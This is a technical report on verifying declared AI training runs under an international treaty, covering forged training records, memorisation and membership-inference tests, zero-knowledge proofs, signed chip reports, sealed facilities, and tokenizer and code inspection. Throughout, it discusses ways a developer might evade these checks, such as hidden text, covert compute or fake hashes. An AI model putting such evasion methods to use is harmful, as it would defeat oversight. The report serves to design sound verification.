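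Baluta and colleagues, as summarised by Suliman and colleagues, argue for a stricter rule, that the Verifier should accept no error at all. The same software and seeds on the same hardware must give the same result, they argue, and no known forging method achieves an exact match. Suliman and colleagues did measure zero error under those conditions with deterministic software, but they consider the rule unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Even with deterministic software, honest training repeated on a different type of GPU had an error of about 10⁻⁶, as large as the error in the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues. This is another reason for a treaty to settle on one type of chip.

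In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) estimated how many possible records could imitate a given update. For records described by d numbers, they proved under certain assumptions that the volume of records matching the update to within a tolerance ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the record barely affects the update. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance ten times tighter reduces this bound by a factor of 10^50. They inferred that forged records would look abnormal and that statistical tests could find them. However, a Prover would search for matching records deliberately, so it might find them even though they are rare. The theory also treats records as continuous quantities, whereas a protein is a string of letters.

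This debate is mostly about hiding one person's record. But a Prover who wanted to pass off a large amount of English text as proteins would have to replace entire batches, where the known methods do worst. It would also have to use genuine proteins from the committed dataset in the order that the seed prescribes. Thudi and colleagues place no restriction on the data order, so their proof does not apply to such a Prover. In principle, someone could design records that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to do so. The question remains open, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution among the research that a treaty would still need.

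### Repeated data and other kinds of training

Choi and colleagues tested only language models, nearly all of them on data used only once in training. They warn that models trained on less data over many passes may need different tests. Many narrow models are trained this way, including the example protein model if it makes ten passes through its dataset. In the one experiment with repeated data, GPT-2 was trained on two passes through the data, each in a different order, and the peaks were still visible in the second pass.

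By the tenth pass, the model has read every declared protein nine times. The peak then depends on the small gain from one more reading, so a Prover who skipped a protein on a single pass would be hard to catch. Frequent checkpoints are essential. Choi and colleagues require at least two per pass, since otherwise the Verifier cannot tell whether a data record was in its assigned segment. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) reports that a different statistical scheme failed to distinguish honest from forged records of an image model's training when checkpoints were five passes apart.

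Scientific data may also weaken the contrast between seen and unseen records. A held-out protein often has close relatives in the training set, so the model may predict it almost as well as one it was trained on. The problem is probably worse for weather, because the atmosphere at noon closely resembles the atmosphere at one o'clock. A Verifier could hold out whole protein families or whole years of weather, but those records might be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The test should work better on larger models, since the peaks were clearer in larger Pythia models. In the smallest Pythia model, the peaks blurred towards the end of training, when the step size was low, but they remained clear in the largest.

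Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own output, does not fit the scheme because the Prover cannot hash data before the model produces them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes this limit and also treats proof that a dataset was not used as an unsolved problem. Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrive in large batches, using a new seed for each batch. This would suit a model like AlphaFold 2, whose developers could commit to the predicted structures before training on them, but not a protein-design model that updates its weights after every few attempts.

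A Verifier could cheaply measure how well the memorisation test works on proteins. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on ten passes through 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 84 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about $230, so the two sides could run dozens of trials, with and without hidden text, before agreeing on the thresholds.

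## Checking a run without seeing its data and weights

To repeat a segment or run the memorisation test, the Verifier has to load the Prover's checkpoints and read its data and code. A company or state may refuse to hand these to a rival even if its declaration is true. The finished protein model takes up only 20 gigabytes, so someone could copy all of it onto one disk. A drug company's private measurements may be worth more than the model. Very little of the code is specific to proteins, so a program that trains protein models efficiently could also help a rival train language models.

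*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is a draft design for monitoring AI data centres under a treaty. It assumes that the Prover wants to break the rules without being caught and that the Verifier wants to steal the weights, code and data. If the dataset is public, only the weights and code still need to be kept secret.

The Prover could prove mathematically that a check would succeed, provide hardware attestation of what its chips ran, or allow the check inside a sealed room that only the result can leave.

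### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. Let C be a public computation, x its public input and y its public output. The Prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

and the Verifier learns nothing more about w. For one training update, x could be the Merkle root of the dataset and the hash of the current weights, and y the hash of the next weights. The secret w would be the batch of data and the weights themselves. The Verifier would learn that training on committed records turned the first set of weights into the second, but would see neither.

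Such proofs rely on random tests that take far less work than the computation they check. In Freivalds' algorithm, a simple example, the Verifier wants to know whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. It picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than recomputing AB, and a wrong C almost always fails it.

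The test needs exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, so the two sides can differ even if C is exactly what an honest chip produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that existing systems avoid this by converting the model to a form of whole-number arithmetic. The proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. This hardly matters when checking a finished model's answer, but a proof of training has to arrive at the exact weights the Prover presents.

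| System | What it proves | Size of model | Time for one proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Kaizen | A complete training update | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | An update to a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |

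Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, comes closest to what a treaty needs, but its example is an image classifier a thousand times smaller than the protein model. zkLLM and VeriLoRA handle models of the right size, but neither proves a full training update.

Speed is the other obstacle. The zkLLM time is for a single A100. At that rate, proving only the forward passes of the protein run would take about 110 million GPU-hours, or 2,600 times as many as the run itself. Sampling 299 random updates would reduce this to about 33,000 GPU-hours, if each update uses 1 million tokens. That is still three-quarters as many as the run itself, and it leaves out the backward pass.

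### Proving small samples of a real run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove exactly what the GPUs computed, including rounding, but only for small random samples. The Prover first publishes the hash described earlier, which covers the model description, the dataset and the starting weights. The description, which stays private, specifies the number formats, the order of additions and the seeds that assign records to batches. The Verifier then picks random records from the committed dataset, and the Prover proves one complete update on them. This first proof links the commitment to a working program.

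During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate numbers in every layer at every update, and the Prover publishes the hashes as a chain. The Prover could in principle invent consistent hashes for a computation that never took place, so the Verifier installs a network tap to hash the traffic between machines independently. A weaker version relies on a network card's signed firmware instead of the tap.

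The Verifier commits to a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the chain of hashes is closed. The seed determines which updates, layers and numbers are checked. The Prover repeats those updates on its own machines and proves that the selected numbers match the published hashes, the network record and the declared calculation. For each large matrix multiplication, the proof recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

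The estimates are for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model. Training it would take 2–10% more computing. Most of the increase comes from deterministic software, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% in the researchers' test on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5–1.5%. Proving a complete update would occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours, so most challenges would cover only one operation or one layer. A realistic mix of some 10,600 challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

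Sampled proofs require more compute relative to the run when the run is small, because the compute for each proof depends on the model's width and depth, not on the length of the run. By a rough scaling, a full-update proof for the protein model would take 700 GPU-hours, a tenth as many as for Llama. The same mix of challenges would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, compared with 42,000 for the run itself, so the Verifier would have to order far fewer challenges.

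Compared with the memorisation test, the scheme does much better on exclusivity. The committed seeds determine which records belong in each batch, so the Verifier can demand proof that the inputs to a random update were those records. If the Prover trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q such demands expose it with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

An addition at the MIRI reporting threshold would be a sixth the size of the protein run. In that case, α is 1.2 and the Verifier needs 26 demands for a 99% chance of detection. Concentrated cheating is as hard to find with this method as with re-execution.

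Silent hardware errors will also cause mismatches, and a single one looks the same as deliberate tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the protein run might contain up to four.

Their estimate of about 36 months to a proof of concept compares with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. I consider it optimistic because it assumes coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has done with the GPU's own rounding, even for a language model with 1 million parameters. The researchers concede that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The first version also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and traffic inside a single machine.

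### Whether a proof could establish "only protein sequences"

The scheme lets the Prover commit to claims before training and prove them as training proceeds. For example, the Prover might claim that total FLOP will stay under a limit or that the run will not use reinforcement learning. For claims about data, the Prover opens randomly chosen records inside the proof, runs a public classifier on them and shows that the classifier flags less than an agreed share. The Verifier sees the result but not the records.

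If the whole dataset is a public release, the Verifier does not need a classifier. It already knows every record and only needs proof that the batches came from the committed root.

For private records, the classifier could be a short program that flags anything other than amino-acid letters. The researchers suggest Hoeffding's inequality for the statistics. If the program flags none of n sampled records, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share of bad records is at most

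√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Showing with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the records fall outside the declaration takes about 15,000 records with this method, but only 299 with the exact formula used earlier. Neither method can show that the run used only the declared kind of data, because that is a claim about every record.

Checking that records contain only the letters used for proteins may be simple enough to do for every record. Suppose the protein run reads 100 billion letters ten times. If checking a letter takes as much work as one of the scheme's table look-ups, checking the whole dataset would take about 420 GPU-hours plus the time for hashing, or little more than 1% of the run. This would prove that every record uses the right alphabet, but not that every record is a protein, since other information could be written in those letters.

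Judging the content would take a trained classifier, which might flag genuine but unfamiliar proteins or pass something that merely resembles a protein. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that claims about content need denser sampling than claims about compute. A skeptic could therefore get strong evidence that private data have the declared format, but only weaker, statistical evidence of what they contain. The private model description also hides the training objective, so the Prover would have to attest to the objective separately.

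### Chips that sign reports

Some chips can produce signed evidence about the software they run, a feature usually sold as confidential computing. The manufacturer stores a private key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and its own firmware and signs a report containing the result. A valid report therefore shows that a genuine chip of a certain type loaded a certain program. The chip also shields the program's memory from the rest of the machine.

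The signature covers the program but not the data. To connect the run to the declared dataset, the two sides would have to agree on a training program that hashes every batch it reads and includes those hashes in the signed report. The Verifier could then check data use and exclusivity at almost normal training speed, without complicated proofs. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which can be used for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale. For extremely sensitive computations, it expects verification to need serious investment in data-centre security.

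A report is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer, because anyone who controls the certificates could vouch for a chip that breaks the rules. China would have to trust NVIDIA, an American company, and the United States would have to trust the maker of any Chinese chip. Cankaya doubts that rival states would accept this, and recommends that the field give up on general-purpose chips that both sides would trust. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

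The Prover also has the chips in its own building, and physical attacks have broken commercial versions of this technology. MIRI notes that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key. Its example is an owner who falsifies a chip's location, but somebody with the key could also sign a false report about training. Signed reports are therefore more useful to a domestic regulator that trusts the manufacturer than to a foreign government.

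### A sealed evaluation facility

In Cankaya's design, each side needs to trust only its own computers. Network taps record what enters and leaves the Prover's machines, and a sealed facility inside the Prover's data centre examines random samples of the record. The two sides share only simple optical parts, such as splitters made by fusing two glass fibres, which inspectors can check under a microscope.

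Cankaya follows a single request to a finished model through the system. It could be a laboratory's request to the protein model.

1. The request arrives over a fibre and the answer leaves over the same one. The tap hashes both as part of a continuous stream of bytes, without interpreting them.
2. A splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The Prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has not leaked anything else. It also converts the optical signal to an electrical one and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. The Verifier gets a copy of the outgoing signal to check that the Prover has not changed the hashes.
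3. The Prover stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
4. Later, the Verifier selects some hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way link.
5. The Prover supplies the matching traffic, along with the weights, software versions and other details needed to repeat the computation.
6. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, separately check the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether the work was permitted.
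7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a minimal result. For a compliant request, this may be no more than the hashes that the Verifier had already selected.

If the Prover cannot supply data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. The Verifier's cluster could deliberately cause disagreements to leak one bit of information each time, so the parties would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

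The clusters need fast GPUs, which neither side can fully inspect. Each side therefore uses a small, simple computer to control its GPUs. This computer gives the GPUs the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, so a compromised GPU cannot just copy that result.

Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. CIVET, a system for examining warheads, uses simple hardware to analyse radiation measurements and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

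For the protein run, the facility could host the checks from the previous two sections. Each cluster, using eight H100s, would take about 13 days to repeat 59 segments. The facility could also run any agreed program on the private data, including an AI inspector. Cankaya cites Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which a language model reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". I expect a program in the facility to give a more convincing answer about private proteins than a zero-knowledge proof, because it can read every record and the parties can repeat the check years later with better software. It would still make mistakes, and some readers of Cankaya's draft objected that frequent false alarms from AI inspectors would let a cheating Prover dismiss a real alarm. The draft doesn't settle how to resolve such cases.

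### Runs that fit on one machine

A tap copies only the traffic that crosses it, so it would miss the exchanges between chips if the protein model were trained inside a single machine. The model's 100-gigabyte checkpoint fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s, which could complete the run in about 219 days.

A tap on the machine's outside connection would record the dataset going in, perhaps only once, and an occasional checkpoint coming out, but not the number of updates in between. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on that number to reveal undeclared training steps, so their scheme would have no independent source for it here. One such machine could complete a run at the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in only 37 days. A treaty could require the Prover to spread the work over several machines with taps between them, but only for declared runs,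 and this may slow training.

Cankaya proposes memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence. The Verifier fills a machine's spare memory with random data and later asks for parts of it at short notice. If the machine responds correctly and fast enough, it has little room for a second model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. But nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's.

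### What exists so far

In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. The programme included zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and re-execution. Most of the parts needed to produce such evidence exist in some form, but I know of no complete system.

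| Approach | Available now | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of training updates for small models, in whole-number arithmetic | Proofs of the backward pass with GPU rounding, and a reliable way to match network traffic to the model's numbers |
| Signed reports | Commercial chips | Protection against an owner with physical access, and a manufacturer that both sides trust |
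| Network taps | Commercial taps for stock exchanges and defence networks | A simple tap that hashes AI traffic at full speed and resists tampering |
| Sealed facility | Nuclear precedents, and exact repetition of a 4-billion-parameter model's output | A working facility with independent clusters, and an agreed procedure for mismatches |

Taps are harder to build for training than for finished models, whose requests and answers are small. The links that carry corrections and checkpoints are so fast that the Verifier may have to sample them at random. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple fibre splitters work at those speeds.

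### Inference first or training as well

This difference has led to a dispute about what to build first. Cankaya would probably start by verifying inference, the use of a finished model, and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Under a general halt, a system for verifying inference would mainly have to confirm that chips were answering permitted requests and not training anything.

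*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on this kind of monitoring, is more pessimistic, arguing that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective. They slow training by restricting communication between servers, but reinforcement learning needs little communication and consists largely of inference. A developer could use the 95% of its computing power that is under verification to generate and score a model's attempts at tasks, and covertly use the other 5% to update the weights.

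Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the initial training first, because every later version of a model is derived from it. In their view, nothing built on an unverified training run can be verified either.

Inference-first verification is useful but incomplete for a treaty that exempts narrow models. It could support the compute claim by showing that the Prover's other chips were not training a second model. But limits on communication would not stop a small run that fits on one machine, and a system designed to confirm that no training is taking place cannot tell permitted training from forbidden training. The exempt runs would need a separate arrangement. Because they are small, the parties could confine them to a few monitored machines beside a sealed facility and repeat them in that facility, without waiting for taps that can keep up with the largest clusters.

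## What code, tokenizer and architecture show about the domain

Re-execution would confirm a language-training program as readily as a protein-training one, so someone has to read the code to identify the domain. Because most of the code is the same in every field, an inspector concentrates on the parts that bring data into the model, the parts that turn its outputs into an answer, and the loss function.

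### What an inspector reads

The data loader is the part of the program that opens files and assembles batches. The inspector checks that it opens only the committed records and does not download or generate others.

The tokenizer is the table that converts the data into numbers. Meta's table for its ESM protein models, including ESM2, contains 25 capital letters (all except J) and two punctuation marks. Twenty of the letters stand for the common amino acids, and the other five for rare, ambiguous or unknown ones. In ESM2, the amino acids M, K and T become the numbers 20, 15 and 11. GPT-2's table has about 50,000 entries, most of them pieces of words. The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the example of "the" with a space before it, which is number 262.

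The input layer holds a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the output layer computes a probability for each token. The core between them holds nearly all the weights, and its dimensions don't depend on the vocabulary. At a width of 4,096, the protein model's input layer would have about 135,000 weights with ESM2's vocabulary of 33 tokens (including control markers) and 206 million with GPT-2's vocabulary. The larger figure is only 2% of the model.

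A large vocabulary is not a sign of language training, because protein models can have one too. *PUMA* (2025) tested vocabularies of 800 to 51,200 entries on a small version of the ESM2 protein architecture, using tokens made of several amino acids. As the vocabulary grew, the vocabulary layers' share of the weights rose from 1.1% to 42.3%.

### Weather grids, molecules and amino acids

GraphCast, a weather model that DeepMind published in 2023, divides the globe into a grid of about a million points. It takes 227 values for each point, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at the present time and six hours earlier. It predicts the same values six hours ahead. The loss is the squared error, with larger grid cells counting for more.

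GraphCast's code has no place for English text. Its input arrays can hold any numbers, but an inspector can test whether they are plausible temperatures and pressures, or compare them with ERA5. GraphCast also has only 37 million parameters, so it would have little capacity for language even if someone rebuilt it to process text. Aurora, a larger weather model from Microsoft, is less restrictive because it accepts different variables and grid resolutions. Its developers adapted it to air pollution and ocean waves, though these are still physical quantities on a map.

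AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules fit together. The model accepts chains of protein, RNA or DNA, and small molecules called ligands, according to Mintlify's documentation page *input format*. The user can enter a ligand in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. A chemistry program then builds a three-dimensional shape from that line, a step that can fail, according to Mintlify's *Specifying Ligands and Modifications*. OpenFold3, a comparable model, also restricts its input to these four types, as NVIDIA's *Example Requests* shows.

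The model's output rules out more kinds of training data than its input does. AlphaFold 3 produces the positions of atoms, and training compares them with known positions, so every training example needs a molecular structure, which an essay doesn't have. But structure models can have several terms in their loss, so the inspector has to read every one. AlphaFold 2's loss included a term for filling gaps in related protein sequences, which is much the same task as filling gaps in text. Public code may not be enough to check the loss. Google DeepMind's repository for AlphaFold 3 contains the code for running the finished model, so the Prover would have to supply the training code.

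ESM2's table excludes less. It has no lower-case letters or spaces, so ordinary English would mostly turn into the marker for unknown characters, but it includes 25 of the 26 capital letters. A table limited to the twenty common amino acids would be stricter, since it lacks O and U. The table is also easy to replace. In Keras, an open library for building neural networks, the ESM tokenizer's vocabulary is a setting, and the example in the *ESMTokenizer* documentation is an English sentence.

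### Evo 2's tokenizer

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has a byte-level tokenizer, which gives each character the number that computers already use to store it, so the DNA letters A, C, G and T become 65, 67, 71 and 84. The source code for NVIDIA's version, *Tokenizer*, accepts any string of text without checking that it is DNA. English text would therefore pass through unchanged, and the word CAT would become the same numbers as the DNA sequence CAT (67, 65, 84).

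This is NVIDIA's implementation, not the Arc Institute's. NVIDIA's *Evo2 Data Preparation* reports that its software exactly reproduced a reference dataset of 343,504 DNA sequences, but a test on DNA cannot show how the original implementation handles other text. NVIDIA's software can drop empty sequences and those with a run of unknown bases, but its listed options don't include a filter for non-DNA characters.

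Accepting other letters can be legitimate, because the software can insert the names of an organism's species, genus and wider groups into its DNA sequence, by default every 131,072 characters. The tag for the bacterium *E. coli* has 131 characters, about 0.1% of that interval. Evo 2's training loss excludes these tags, so the model takes them as input but is not trained to generate them.

A Verifier could ask for stricter limits that would take almost no extra work to add. A filter could allow only DNA letters outside the tags, and the tags could have their own short list of tokens. The inspector would also need the command that started the run, because NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe* names the tokenizer file there. The main program would not show which file the Prover used, so the commitment should include the tokenizer's hash.

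Reading data byte by byte is not specific to biology. *EvaByte* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues) describes a byte-level language model with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion bytes of text, mathematics and code. Its training took about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula, almost the same as the protein example. Its developers report that it rivalled open models with ordinary tokenizers. Evo 2's architecture is not specific to DNA either, since Together AI released an earlier version of it as a language model in 2023.

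The table ranks the four models by how much their code excludes, starting with the most restrictive.

| Model | Input | Output | Changes needed to train on English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphCast | Weather values on a fixed global grid | The same values six hours later | New input, grid, output and loss |
| AlphaFold 3 | Protein, RNA and DNA chains, and ligands | Positions of atoms | New output and loss, and most of the input |
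| ESM2 | 25 letters and two punctuation marks | Probabilities for hidden amino acids | A new table and the layers attached to it, or none for text in capitals without J or spaces |
| Evo 2 | Any character | Probabilities for the next character | None |

*Evo 2*, the developers' software page, lists a training dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens. Training the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on that dataset would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap in MIRI's draft. Evo 2 would therefore need a carve-out, although its code gives the weakest evidence of a narrow domain.

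### The training objective

ESM2 and Evo 2 both rely mainly on the loss described earlier, which depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. ESM2 fills gaps using the rest of the sequence, whereas Evo 2 predicts each token from the tokens before it. Both calculations are the same whether the tokens are amino acids, DNA letters or parts of English words. Protein researchers took the gap-filling version from language models. For example, *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) trains a protein model with it and credits it to BERT, a Google language model.

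A run that starts from random weights should have a first loss near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 3.5 for ESM2's 33 tokens and 10.8 for GPT-2's vocabulary. If the first recorded loss is much lower, the model had probably already learned something. A first loss near the expected value is only weak evidence of random weights, because a trained core with new input and output layers would also start near it.

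Reading the loss function can still rule out some undeclared purposes, because it would show whether the program rewards the model for completing tasks or trains it to imitate another model's output.

### New layers around a trained core

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested how much of a language model can stay unchanged when the data change. They froze the core of GPT-2 and attached new input and output layers. Besides these layers, they trained only the weights that mark positions in a sequence and some that rescale numbers between layers. One of their seven tasks was to assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds, or overall shapes, from its amino acids. By their formulas, they trained about 1.8 million of 124 million weights for this task, or 1.4%.

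| Core | Accuracy on protein folds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2, trained on text and frozen | 12.7% |
| Random weights with the same average and spread as GPT-2's in each layer, frozen | 11.0% |
| Ordinary random weights, frozen | 9.3% |
| Trained on images, frozen | 7.5% |
| Similar model trained entirely on the protein task | 9% |

These scores are all low, and the last comes from earlier work with a smaller model. Half of GPT-2's advantage over ordinary random weights also disappears once the random weights have the right scale. Still, the GPT-2 core worked behind a protein interface without any change to the layers that relate one amino acid to another. Training speed would not have exposed the GPT-2 core either, since it needed about as many updates on the protein task as the ordinary random core.

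Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, contradicted the claim that a frozen core is as good as a fully trained one. They repeated four of the seven tasks, though not the protein one, and found that Lu and colleagues had used a step size too large for models whose weights were all being trained. With a suitable step size, frozen GPT-2 reached 66.3% on a standard set of small images, compared with 77.8% for the same architecture trained from scratch.

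But Rothermel and colleagues also found that starting from GPT-2's weights and retraining all of them did about as well as starting from random weights, or better. On a harder version of the image task, where the model reads one pixel at a time, the model started from GPT-2 scored 67.8%, compared with 62.0% for the one started from random weights. The correction therefore doesn't help a Verifier. A developer may still have a good technical reason to start from a language model, and because the best method changes every weight, the finished core need not match the original.

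Scientific developers now routinely build on existing language models. *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025) describes a group of models that attach a protein-reading component to a frozen language model. ProLLaMA's developers retrained a language model on proteins with a new vocabulary. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) argues that such a model cannot use its language reasoning on proteins. Even if that is right, the model may still be able to reason when the input is language, which capability tests can check.

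A more recent example is LOGOS, which Li, Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba and Renmin University (*Speaking the Language of Science*, 2026). It handles proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials, and it matched or beat specialised models on a range of tasks. The researchers further trained a general language model on 44.87 billion tokens of scientific data, and found that inheriting all of its weights worked better than the other starting points they compared. They suggest that scientific AI should share its architecture and training methods with language models. If they are right, a treaty that required random starting weights would exclude some of the best scientific models.

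### Inherited starting weights

A protein interface limits what data the current run can use, but doesn't show what data the core was trained on before. That undeclared training can take far more computation than the declared run. If the 8-billion-parameter version of LOGOS went through its scientific data once, the further training took about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a language model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, a common amount, takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the scientific data would account for 0.3% of the computation behind the finished model.

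None of the checks on the current run would reveal the other 99.7%. The chip-hours and energy would match the declaration, every batch would come from the committed records, and a re-run from the first checkpoint would succeed. The declared work would also fall below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

The code for starting a training run from random weights can be very similar to the code for starting from already trained weights. In Keras' *ESMBackbone model* documentation, the default command creates an ESM2 model with random weights, and another command loads pretrained ones. NVIDIA's training program for Evo 2 can also start from an existing model, according to NVIDIA's *bionemo evo2 Overview*. An inspector who reads the program will see that both options are possible, but needs a record of the actual run to know which one the Prover used.

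*PUMA* states that its encoder started from random weights and that the researchers used no released weights. Such a statement is enough for a scientific paper, but it is easy to make, so a distrustful Verifier needs the first checkpoint, which it can compare with the weights that a committed seed produces. A match only helps if the later checkpoints can be shown to follow from the first, so the Verifier should always re-run the opening segment of training.

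If the Prover declares that a run starts from an existing model's weights, the Verifier has to trace that model's training history as well. A hash can confirm that the starting weights belong to a particular public model, but most developers of such models do not publish their training data. OPEN-1B is an exception, but it is a language model, so even a perfect record of its training would not make a protein model built on it narrow. Such a run would be better described as further training of a general model, which the MIRI draft permits only up to 10^23 FLOP.

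## Statistical tests for undeclared text in a finished model

If a protein model began as a language model, or if the Prover mixed English text into its training, the finished weights may still carry traces of that text. Computer scientists have developed tests for such traces because of privacy and copyright disputes, in which people suspect that a company trained a model on their medical records or books. The Verifier can run these tests without the checkpoints or the training code, and only has to measure the finished model's loss on items the Verifier chooses.

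### Testing a single item

Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data. Like the memorisation test for checkpoints, it looks for an unusually low loss. The simplest version flags every item whose loss falls below a threshold. This can wrongly flag predictable items, because a passage full of stock phrases has a low loss even in language models that weren't trained on it.

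A reference model, which did not train on the item, helps to correct for this:

score(x) = L(x; tested model) − L(x; reference model).

Suppose a passage has a loss of 2.38 in the tested model and 2.45 in the reference model. The score is −0.07, but that means little until the tester knows how much the loss varies between models by chance. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced a method called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) that measures this variation. The tester trains many reference models, some with the item and some without, and fits a normal distribution to the losses in each group. If ℓ is the tested model's loss, the likelihood ratio is

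Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ).

If the average loss is 2.40 for models trained with the passage and 2.45 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, a loss of 2.38 is about 2.5 times as likely for a model that trained on the passage as for one that didn't. An "offline" version of the test uses only models trained without the passage. In the example, 8% of these models would have a loss of 2.38 or less. This version suits a Verifier who can train models on the declared data but doesn't know what the Prover may have added.

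Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, the probability that a random training item looks more familiar to the model than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini and colleagues argue that this average is an inadequate measure, and that a good test should identify training items while wrongly flagging at most one unseen item in 1,000. Their standard also suits a treaty, where a false accusation could have serious consequences.

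### Results on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) applied five tests to the Pythia models, whose training data are public. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2025) examined whether stronger tests would do better by training more than 4,000 models to run LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) returned to the tests that need less compute, with a cleaner comparison. It took a checkpoint from the middle of training and compared data the model had already been trained on with data it was about to be trained on.

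| Study | Models tested | Reference models | AUC for single items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million to 12 billion parameters | None, or one existing model | Below 0.6, except on computer code (up to 0.72) |
| Hayes and colleagues | GPT-2 type, 10 million to 1 billion | 128, trained for the purpose | 0.55–0.70 after one pass through the data |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion | None | 0.49–0.51, none significantly better than guessing |

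Duan and colleagues give two reasons for these poor results. Training passes over a huge amount of text about once, so any one passage has little effect on the model. Text left out of training also overlaps heavily with the training text. In an average biomedical paper that was left out, 41% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data.

The first reason applies less to narrow models, which are often trained for many passes over their data. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last. But LiRA is expensive because each reference model costs about as much to train as the tested model. In the protein example, 128 reference models would cost about $15 million at the lower rental price.

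Training text is easier to identify in fine-tuned models. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, looking at the tokens the fine-tuned model still predicted wrongly. They identified 14.0% of the training items, compared with 1.8% for earlier work, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other items. A Verifier could use the same approach on a declared run that starts from a known public model.

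### Comparisons between different periods

Several earlier studies reported much better results, at least partly because of a flaw in their design. They compared older Wikipedia articles from a model's training data with articles written after that data was collected, which the model could not have been trained on. The two groups differ in much more than whether the model was trained on them, because newer articles mention newer events and use different phrases.

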